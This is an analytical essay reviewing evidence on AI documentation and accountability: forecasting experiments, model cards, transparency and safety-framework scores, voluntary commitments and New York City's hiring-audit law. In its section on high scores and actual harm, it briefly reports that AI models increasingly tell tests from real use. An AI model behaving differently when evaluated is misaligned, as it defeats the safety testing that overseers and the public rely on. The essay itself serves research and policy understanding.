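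Many documents are written for readers whose views the writers can predict. Our lender's impact assessment goes to a senior manager, and if he has already promised the board a launch in March, everyone who works on the assessment knows what he wants to read. Some organisations judge their own assessments. Metcalf and colleagues cite privacy impact assessments, in which agencies assess their own effect on privacy and then assert that the assessment is adequate. Anthropic's risk reports go to its chief executive, but also to at least 200 employees and in part to outside reviewers such as METR, whose objections are harder to predict. If the laboratory results carry over, adding such readers should improve a report more than making it longer.

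### Judging the reasoning or the result

A written justification holds people accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability), rather than only for its result (outcome accountability). Most researchers have favoured process accountability, but *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov et al., 2017) points out that the supporting experiments usually lasted a single session and used stable tasks whose answers the experimenters already knew. Few decisions about AI are made under these conditions.

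Chang and colleagues ran a much longer experiment, with 1,850 people in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, participants could estimate the probability of up to 137 world events, such as North Korea testing a long-range missile before a certain date. They could also write down their reasons and revise their forecasts. After everyone had the same forecasting training, the researchers randomly assigned them to be judged on their accuracy, their reasoning, or both equally. Some worked alone and others in teams.

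Forecasters judged on process received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it came from ratings by other trained forecasters, who judged how useful each person's written reasons were and how well that person applied the training. The other half came from measures of activity that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, including how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they put in their explanations. Participants knew roughly how the researchers calculated this half but not which measures they used, so cheating would have been hard.

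Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score. They squared the difference between the forecast and the outcome for each possible answer (counting the outcome as 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the others), then added up the squares. If a forecaster gives a 75% chance to an event that then occurs, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages.

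| What forecasters answered for | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Their reasoning | 0.33 |
| Their reasoning and accuracy | 0.30 |
| Their accuracy | 0.28 |

The forecasters judged on accuracy did best, and their lead over those judged on reasoning grew with time. The lead was modest, roughly the difference on yes-or-no questions between always giving the correct answer a probability of 63% (a score of about 0.28) and always giving it 59% (about 0.33).

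A separate group of forecasters read the written reasons, without the author's name or probability estimate, and could then revise their own forecasts. Reasons from people judged on process improved these readers' accuracy more than reasons from people judged only on results. This is encouraging for the second of Selbst's goals, because a written explanation can help readers even when writing it did not give the author the best forecast. Judging people on both process and results was a fair compromise, producing better forecasts than judging process alone and more useful explanations than judging results alone.

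Forecasters who were not accountable to anyone did worse than a comparison group judged on accuracy, scoring 0.41 against 0.28. But Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were not well matched. The unaccountable forecasters also received no feedback, which alone may have made their forecasts worse. More people dropped out when judged on process. Among those working alone, 78% stayed to the end, compared with 86% of those judged on accuracy. Chang and colleagues add that they could test only one version of each system, and that a better way of scoring reasoning might have narrowed the gap between people judged on process and those judged on accuracy.

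One explanation for the result is that people judged on process stay close to standard practice because it protects them from blame. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) describes a balance between mindless conformity and reckless deviation. Tetlock and Mellers report a similar concern that process accountability can become a bureaucratic ritual in which analysts spend their effort convincing superiors of their rigour.

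They also show how people can game outcome accountability. Division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, so they changed the timing of shipments and paid early for services they had not yet received. This lost the company money overall. Our lender could similarly meet its limit on wrongful refusals by discouraging doubtful applicants from applying.

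The choice between the two also depends on how soon anyone learns the result. Tournament forecasters saw questions resolved about three times a month. Our lender waits months or years to learn who defaults, and can only estimate its wrongful refusals. A frontier developer may never get a clear result. If the developer prevents an attack after a warning in a risk report, the warning may look mistaken. Tetlock and Mellers call this a self-negating prophecy and list it among the standard objections to scoring analysts on accuracy.

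Written documents can still contain scorable predictions. In our sample justification, the lender predicts how many extra good and bad loans its plan will produce, and it could compare that forecast with its records a year or two later. A developer cannot wait for a catastrophe to test its forecasts, but it could predict how many weeks outside testers will need to find a serious jailbreak. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that regularly scoring such forecasts would be a useful addition to reviews of the reasoning.

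### Experiments with AI documents

The closest thing to a trial of impact assessments is a classroom study by Johnson and Heidari (2023), *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*. In it, 38 students on an AI ethics course worked in teams of three or four for 80 minutes. Each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users. Each team completed one of three real forms, from the Canadian government, Microsoft or the US Chief Information Officers Council. Half the teams assessed an imaginary general-purpose video chatbot, and the others assessed a version that interviewed job candidates. All the students answered the same questions before and after the exercise.

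Half the students changed their minds about which value, such as safety or fairness, was most urgent for their product. On a five-point scale, their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, and 15 of the 19 who changed their rating became more concerned. They also gave machine learning experts slightly more responsibility for dealing with harms (4.50, up from 4.24). Afterwards, more of them proposed specific remedies, and some raised problems that nobody had listed before, such as job losses.

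These before-and-after figures are weak evidence that the forms changed students' minds. Every team filled one in, so there was no comparison group, and an hour of ordinary discussion might have had the same effect. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and call their numbers suggestive.

The differences between the forms are more informative, because students were assigned to teams at random. Five students listed stereotyping as a main concern afterwards, all of whom had used Microsoft's form, which explicitly raised it. Several students became concerned about children after using the American form, the only one that asked about them. So a form can make people notice a harm, but it may do little to help them notice harms that its designers left out. One student complained that nothing in the Canadian form had made the team think about which groups the product might harm most.

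Selbst prefers open-ended questions because nobody has to foresee every problem in order to write them. But one student wrote that the quality of the answers "depends heavily on the reliability and creativity" of the team. Closed questions are easier to answer, but they make it tempting to choose answers that produce the desired score. A student who was confused by Canada's points system suggested showing teams which alternative choices would give a lower score. A department could use this feature to find a safer design, or to lower its score without making the design safer.

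Within a single class, another student noticed that many of the Canadian questions about precautions concerned whether a procedure existed, without specifying what it should contain. This leaves room for symbolic compliance, as Edelman's theory would predict.

Many teams also struggled because they did not know enough about the product. This was partly because the exercise gave them only a one-paragraph description, but real teams may also not know what data or model they will use until later in a project, when the design is harder to change. The forms also worked less well for the general-purpose chatbot, whose uses were hard to foresee. This is a serious limitation for developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, whose main products are general-purpose models.

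In *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Boyd (2021) studied professional engineers as they thought aloud while examining an unfamiliar dataset. As the title indicates, datasheets helped them notice ethical problems in the data. This supports the idea that a document can inform its readers, but it doesn't test the claim by Gebru and colleagues that writing a datasheet improves the thinking of the people who created the data.

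*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) presents a short card that gives an AI system's purpose and legal risk level, its benefits, its risks with their remedies, and a way to report problems. In an experiment, 235 people (AI developers, compliance experts and members of the American public) each used either the card or a full impact assessment report to write an email for or against a proposed AI system. In all three groups, people with the card finished sooner and wrote better emails.

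The result is useful for anyone who has to present an assessment to the public, though the researchers were testing their own design. But every participant had an assessment of some kind, so the experiment cannot show whether people make better decisions with one than without. A well-argued email can also recommend the wrong thing. Bogucka and colleagues mention an earlier study in which non-experts understood a short model card better than a long one but found the AI slightly less trustworthy. The lower trust may not be a drawback of the short format if the AI did not deserve more trust.

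### What practitioners do under pressure

Deadlines and clients, which are absent from a classroom, seem to decide how much weight many companies give to fairness. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 people who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries, most of them in teams of four to twelve. When weighing fairness against performance, usability and deadlines, sixteen described it as excluded, six treated it as negotiable and four treated it as a core value. Sixteen also put software features ahead of fairness, which one of them called "a cherry on top of the cake".

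Documentation was just as uneven. Eleven participants recorded fairness requirements on shared digital platforms, but ten reported no official documentation. An AI engineer who worked in banking and telecommunications said her team dealt with fairness in internal meetings.

Only three participants used explicit fairness metrics. Eleven relied on general performance measures such as accuracy, and twelve did little or no evaluation of fairness. Accuracy is a poor substitute for fairness metrics because it can hide differences between groups. In our original lender example, the model correctly classifies 1,720 of 2,000 applicants, but this 86% accuracy does not reflect the fourfold gap in wrongful refusals between the two groups.

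The interviews offer some support for compulsory documents. A data science manager said that fairness would lose out "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement". An ML developer said that his team faced no trade-off over fairness because it had no fairness requirement. Requiring teams to choose and justify a fairness criterion would at least give them one.

Putting fairness on the list may not be enough, though. One computer vision engineer would meet the deadline and tell her supervisor or customer that some fairness problems remained. That is honest and may help the customer, but a company could disclose such problems in every impact assessment and never fix them. Other teams act on fairness without documenting it. An AI engineer in telecommunications said that her company had too little data on women and people with dark skin, so its own staff created and labelled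 more. She also said that the company did not measure fairness. An inspector who looked only at documents would probably rate the company poorly, even though it had taken a practical step that many well-documented projects may not have.

Boufaied and colleagues interviewed a small, varied sample that included people who worked on wireless communication and remote sensing, where fairness between groups of people may seldom come up. The share who neglect fairness could therefore be lower among lenders. The interviewees also described their own behaviour, and some may have made it sound better than it was. Even so, their answers fit Selbst's expectation that a firm's existing priorities will shape what it does about fairness.

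The interviews and the experiments with AI documents measured what people noticed, felt, wrote or remembered. They did not measure whether a document changed a finished system or prevented harm. A lender could run a more direct test with its old loan files. It could randomly assign half its teams to write a justification before building a credit model, give the other teams the same time without the writing, and compare how often each model would have refused people who repaid their loans. The files would cover only applicants who had received loans, so the test would miss some wrongful refusals, but it would show whether writing the document had changed the model.

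## Surveys of what developers publish and whether they keep their promises

Surveys of published documents are far larger than the experiments, but they cover only what developers choose to publish. Suppose our lender wants to build its credit model on someone else's language model. Before choosing one, it can read the model's card, the developer's other disclosures and perhaps a frontier safety framework. Researchers have surveyed what these documents contain and, in a few cases, checked whether developers kept their promises.

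### Model cards

Most of the evidence on model cards comes from Hugging Face, where anyone can read them. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 of these cards in *What's documented in AI?* Most models with substantial downloads had a card, but some cards were much more informative than others. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) noted in *MetaGAI* that developers often omitted the sections on evaluation and limitations or left them incomplete. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* that many projects also leave the section on environmental impact blank. The section on limitations would matter most to our lender, because that is where a developer would say that nobody had tested the model on loan applications.

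Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none. Weekly downloads tended to rise afterwards, though the correlation was only moderate. Downloads measure adoption rather than safety, and a fuller card may attract users because it explains how to run the model. If the model is biased, more users means more harm. A good card could even reduce downloads, for example if our lender read about a model's weaknesses and chose another.

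More recent counts have found a similar imbalance. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 60% named uses for which the model was unsuitable. About 20% discussed interpretability, or how people can understand why the model produces a given output. Yang and colleagues studied 240 popular projects and found that developers reported a lot about performance and too little about risk and accountability. They chose well-maintained projects, so the typical project's documentation is probably worse.

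Puhlfürß and colleagues drew 43 requirements from the ethical guidelines they had collected and checked ten model cards for each one. Earlier studies had praised five of these cards, and the other five belonged to models that were trending on Hugging Face. All ten explained the quality of the data, the training process or the results, but none explained how the developer would keep the model accurate over time. This is a serious omission for a credit model, because the pattern of defaults can change in a recession. Four of the five praised cards assessed the risks of using the model, compared with two of the five trending ones. Ten cards are too few to estimate how common these gaps are. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that the original template partly caused them, because it put ethical considerations at the end under a vague heading.

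In the largest survey, reported in *AdaQE-CG*, Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026) scored 123,013 model cards for completeness. More popular models tended to have more complete cards. This fits the experiment by Liang and colleagues, but popularity could also lead to more complete cards, since developers with many users get many questions. Cards for text generation models, by far the largest category, tended to be slightly less complete than others. The sample included only models with an associated scientific paper, so it probably makes documentation on Hugging Face look better than it is.

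### Cards written by machines

Zhang, Sattari and colleagues built their collection to train and test a system that writes cards automatically. For each field, the system generates a question and uses a language model to find relevant passages in the scientific paper and on the model's web page. It drafts an answer, checks it for gaps and searches again with a more precise question, until another round would add little. If a field is still empty, the system writes an entry based on the cards of similar models.

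Language models acting as judges rated the system's model cards about as highly as human-written ones and its data cards (the equivalent for datasets) more highly. Human judges ranked the system second among the methods tested. Searching the paper is clearly useful, because developers often publish a test result and then forget to put it on the card. Borrowing from other cards is much riskier. If a credit model's card lacks a limitations section, the system might fill the gap with the limitations of another credit model. The entry would look plausible, but the lender would learn nothing about the model it was going to use.

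*MetaGAI*, by some of the same researchers, tested how well language models write cards from a scientific paper alone. It found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source, as one would expect if models fill more fields by guessing. The researchers also compared drafts of each card by three different models. The entries on ethical considerations were very similar, mainly because the sources contained so little on the subject. Our lender might mistake such agreement for confirmation.

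Automation also makes a complete card weaker evidence that the developer took care. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and 80% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones complete their cards by hand. A reader who sees a complete card can then be 80% confident that the developer is careful. If a generator completes everyone's card, that figure falls to 50%, the same as before the reader saw the card. Zhang, Sattari and colleagues cite an analysis of two million models that found documentation was getting worse as cards became templated and automatically generated.

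Gebru and colleagues objected to automating datasheets because the writer would no longer reflect on the data. If a small team would otherwise publish nothing, a generated card that is faithful to its sources is probably still an improvement. But readers should give more weight to what a generator cannot produce from a paper, such as new test results with the code to repeat them.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

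*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 89% of the time, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then respond with corrections and new information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

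The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The averages for individual topics varied a great deal:

| Topic | Average score |
|---|---|
| Size, content and availability of the training data | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
| Risks | 32% |
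| Capabilities | 40% |
| Acceptable-use policy | 69% |
| Release | 69% |
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% |

Our lender could therefore find out from any of these companies what it may not do with the model, but rarely what data the model was trained on. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. They also suspect companies disclose little about risks because doing so could expose them to liability. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models could do, which helps sell the models. Only four published risk evaluations when they released the model, and only three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

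The average score had been 58 in 2024, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta's fell from 60 to 31. These comparisons are weak evidence of a decline, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and the researchers made several others stricter. They also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and two Chinese developers.

Better evidence comes from what particular companies stopped doing. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was still among the three most transparent companies. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14. The team searched for public information on the other companies it scored, and those companies scored about half as much on average. Part of that gap arises because a company writing its own report can disclose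 things that outsiders could not have found.

Companies seem to have a lot of choice in how much they disclose. IBM received every point for the data and computing power behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral received none. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers need more information because they take on some of the model's risks. If so, our lender may be able to get more information from a developer by making disclosure a condition of buying.

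A company can score highly even if the practices it discloses are bad. Meta reported that training its model produced 1,999 tons of greenhouse gases, but it could have earned the same point for emissions by reporting ten times as much. A company can also earn some points by disclosing that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. This is a reasonable way to score transparency, but it makes the Index a poor guide to which model is safest.

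### Scores for frontier safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the frameworks that twelve companies published after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It uses 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs its own decisions. A framework's score on each criterion ranges from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary coverage.

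Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Six other companies, including Mistral, had made the same promise in Seoul but published no framework. Counting each of them as zero would lower the median to about 14%.

Some gaps were nearly universal. No company scored above 10% on searching for kinds of risk it had not already listed. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words like "severe" without making them measurable. Most had only research plans for addressing the danger that people might lose control of a model. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most did not mention a senior executive dedicated to risk.

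Stelling and colleagues also combined the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all of these provisions would score 54%, three times the median. Since some company has already written each provision, this is evidence that better frameworks are possible, though not that a small developer could afford them all.

The scores are low partly because of the criteria, which Stelling and colleagues call an aspirational benchmark. They took the criteria from an earlier proposal whose lead author is one of them, and they accept that frontier AI has had far less time than aviation to develop its methods. They work or worked at SaferAI, a research organisation that helped write the framework of G42, which came third. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were too generous. The Anthropic policy they scored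 was an older version, from May 2025, so the 34% does not apply to the current one.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that they scored whether a framework contains a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could define a precise capability threshold, set it far too high and still score well. It could also ignore its own framework. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Conversely, a company may take more precautions than it writes down.

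The scoring also favours firm promises over phrases like "we may consider", which makes sense if the purpose is to let outsiders hold companies to their word. But a company that breaks a promise to pause would outscore one that pauses without having promised anything. A vague framework is therefore weak evidence of how a company will behave, though it gives outsiders few commitments to cite if the company behaves badly.

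### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had met them.

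The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Anthropic 80%, while Apple, which had had only a few months to comply, scored 13%. Companies scored especially badly on protecting their model weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none received full marks.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures private. Wan and colleagues found that by the end of 2025, eight of their 13 companies disclosed measures against theft of their models, partly because the Index had prompted some of them to do so. Some companies that scored zero earlier may therefore have been acting on their commitments without saying so publicly.

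Other scores were probably too high. Fourteen companies received full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them did not make models that produce either. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the commitments, such as a promise to "advance privacy", were so vague. Two scorers working separately agreed on only 76% of the indicators, and Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the wording.

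Even a perfect score would not show that a promise had changed a company's behaviour. Every company kept the promise to report what its models could do, which it had a commercial reason to do anyway. None met the indicator for helping citizens understand the technology, which would have benefited them much less. This pattern would be expected if companies mostly did what already suited them. Measuring the effect of the promises requires knowing what the same companies would have done without them, or at least what they were doing before they signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did to meet each one and whether this was a change.

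### High scores and actual harm

It is still uncertain whether companies with better frameworks cause less harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 and note that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature", with "significant evidence gaps". According to the report itself, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test before release may miss a dangerous ability. A developer could therefore follow an excellent framework exactly and still release a dangerous model.

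A developer may also not know what harm its model has done. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that Anthropic came first in a safety ranking published by the Future of Life Institute in July 2026, although the industry as a whole failed on "existential" threats. Seven experts graded nine companies for the ranking. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) adds that the panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a missile strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, and that even such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a person made the final decision. If he is right about the red lines, Anthropic could have kept all its published promises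 even if its model was used in the strike.

Comparing companies' scores with their records of harm would be difficult because the Transparency Index gives points for disclosing security incidents and misuse. A company that hides its incidents would score lower on transparency but appear safer, so a naive comparison could suggest that openness causes harm. Researchers would need incident counts that do not depend on what companies disclose, adjusted for how many people use each model, but companies rarely publish usage figures.

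## New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring software

The companies in these surveys mostly chose what to publish, but New York City removed some of that choice for hiring software. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the city was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the law took effect on 5 July 2023.

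### What an employer has to do

Suppose our lender is hiring loan officers for its New York office and buys software that scores applications. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers tools that use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation. It applies only when the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgement in hiring or promotion.

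The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. The law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. Our lender needs an audit if it gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview and a written test 30% each, but not if it uses the same software and gives the score 30% and the others 35% each. The lender itself judges whether its use of the score meets the definition.

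If the law applies, an independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias by race and sex within the past year, and the lender must post a summary of the results on its website. Langley (2026) explains in *NYC Local Law 144* that the lender must also tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days in advance and say which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must say that applicants may request a different process, but the lender need not provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

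Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day.

The law requires employers to publish their audit results but sets no threshold those results must meet. If our lender's tool advanced men at five times the rate of women, the lender could publish that result, send its notices and keep using the tool without violating it. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but DCWP does not enforce them. Local Law 144 is meant to work through publicity, by leading applicants to avoid employers with bad results and employers to demand fairer tools.

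### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Employers must publish the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

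The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, the limit under the four-fifths rule. If the software had advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78, which American federal agencies would generally regard as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, calls the limit a rule of thumb. An employer can lose in court even with a ratio above 0.8, and may have a lawful explanation for a lower one, such as a test that measures something the job requires. Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate the same ratio but never mentions the four-fifths rule.

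Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the calculation leaves them out. Suppose another 40 people apply without giving their sex, and 10 of them advance. The published ratio is still 0.8, but the true one depends on who they are:

| The 40 unrecorded applicants | Women who advance | Men who advance | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.80 |
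| All women | 50 of 140 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| All men | 40 of 100 | 60 of 140 | 0.93 |

For tools that give scores, the law instead has the auditor calculate the share of each group that scores above the median, even though few employers would use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above it, which gives a ratio of 0.92, close to parity. If our lender interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate, but the published ratio is still 0.92.

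*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) points out another limit of impact ratios: equal selection rates do not show that a tool evaluates qualifications accurately. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas, which sells auditing software, so they have an interest in broader audits, but the criticism is sound. As in lending, equal selection rates can also conflict with equal error rates.

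### How many employers published anything

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, Wright and colleagues found 18 employers with an audit and 13 with a notice. The proportions were similar among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, where 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to restaurants or warehouses.

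The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer that published nothing might not use such software, or might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover its software. It might send its notices by email, be unaware of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or paid for one and hidden the result. Only some of these explanations are lawful, and an outsider cannot tell which one applies.

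Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate a violation rate without knowing how many employers the law covers. Eighteen audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but 6% if 300 did.

Of the 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another company posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool. The company may have been cautious, or may have wanted credit for the audit without accepting a legal duty to conduct it.

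Even when the documents existed, they were of little use to applicants. Students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 or more pages, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the audits explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant who found a ratio of 0.75 would also need to know how fair human reviewers were, but no law requires employers to publish the same ratio for them.

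### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, spending hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which included audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software may only store CVs or schedule interviews, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how many companies broke the law either.

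Gerchick and colleagues found that in 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios out of 386, or 2.3%, but much of the difference could come from counting audits instead of ratios. Wright and colleagues had 13 distinct reports with about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

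Missing data make even the good results doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the auditor reported that some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits these applicants outnumbered the rest. An audit must state how many applicants were left out, but need not state how many of them advanced. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated a range for each ratio, assuming that all the missing applicants belonged to one group and that either none or all of them had advanced. For the women in our example, the range would run from 0.57 to 1.14. Under this assumption, which they acknowledge is deliberately extreme, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%.

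Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Ratios for small groups can easily mislead, because in a group of five applicants, one more success raises the selection rate by 20 percentage points. But Wright and colleagues found that the exception removed a fifth of all ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the exception, but publishing the raw numbers for small groups and combining them over several years might be better.

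The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too few records of real applicants, and 16% of the reports relied on such data. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores give every large group a ratio close to 1 however biased the tool is, so this audit could not have detected discrimination.

Auditors may also pool real records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose our lender's software advances 50 of 100 men but only 25 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. Nine other employers each advance 50 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women. The pooled ratio is 0.91, and our lender can publish it as the result for its tool. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies on tools from the vendor HireVue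 seemed to share some underlying results.

Auditors calculated the ratio in different ways. It cannot exceed 1 when each group is compared with the most selected group, as the definition requires, but 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1. Some auditors had used a different group as the standard. Applicants therefore might not be able to compare two employers' ratios.

Some companies claimed success despite these problems. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but its public summary omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

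### Enforcement by the city

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. The public can use DCWP's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* to report an employer that used a tool without the required audit. But to make a well-founded complaint, a rejected applicant would have to know that software scored her, that the score counted more than any other factor, and that the employer had no audit. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025.

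In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement and called that enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the findings. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. These are unproven, and one company may account for several, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few close calls. DCWP's reviewers had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

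DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, performs bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. DCWP promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations could help most, because they may reveal how much a recruiter relies on a score, which the published summaries don't show.

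The agency has also become more aggressive under Sam Levine, who took over in 2026 after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the agency now has more money and staff and a new research division for data-heavy investigations. In an autumn speech, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws as part of the city's approach to AI, The Chief reported in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Employers now have more reason to expect an inspection. But many of the initiatives WilmerHale lists concern consumer issues, such as hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so investigators will have to divide their time between these and hiring audits.

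### Why an employer might publish nothing

If our lender's audit gives a ratio of 0.6 for Black applicants, the lender can publish the result, which gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. If publishing makes a lawsuit costing $2 million five percentage points more likely, the expected cost is $100,000. The lender can instead hide the result. If there is a 2% chance that DCWP imposes the maximum yearly fine, the expected cost is about $11,000. Or the lender can cut the weight of the score from 40% to 30%, which might cost nothing and would take the tool out of the law's scope.

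Some evidence suggests that employers think this way. In a companion study to *Null Compliance*, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fell below the four-fifths threshold. One employer took down an audit that showed low ratios for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. If employers mostly publish good results, the public audits make hiring software look fairer than it is.

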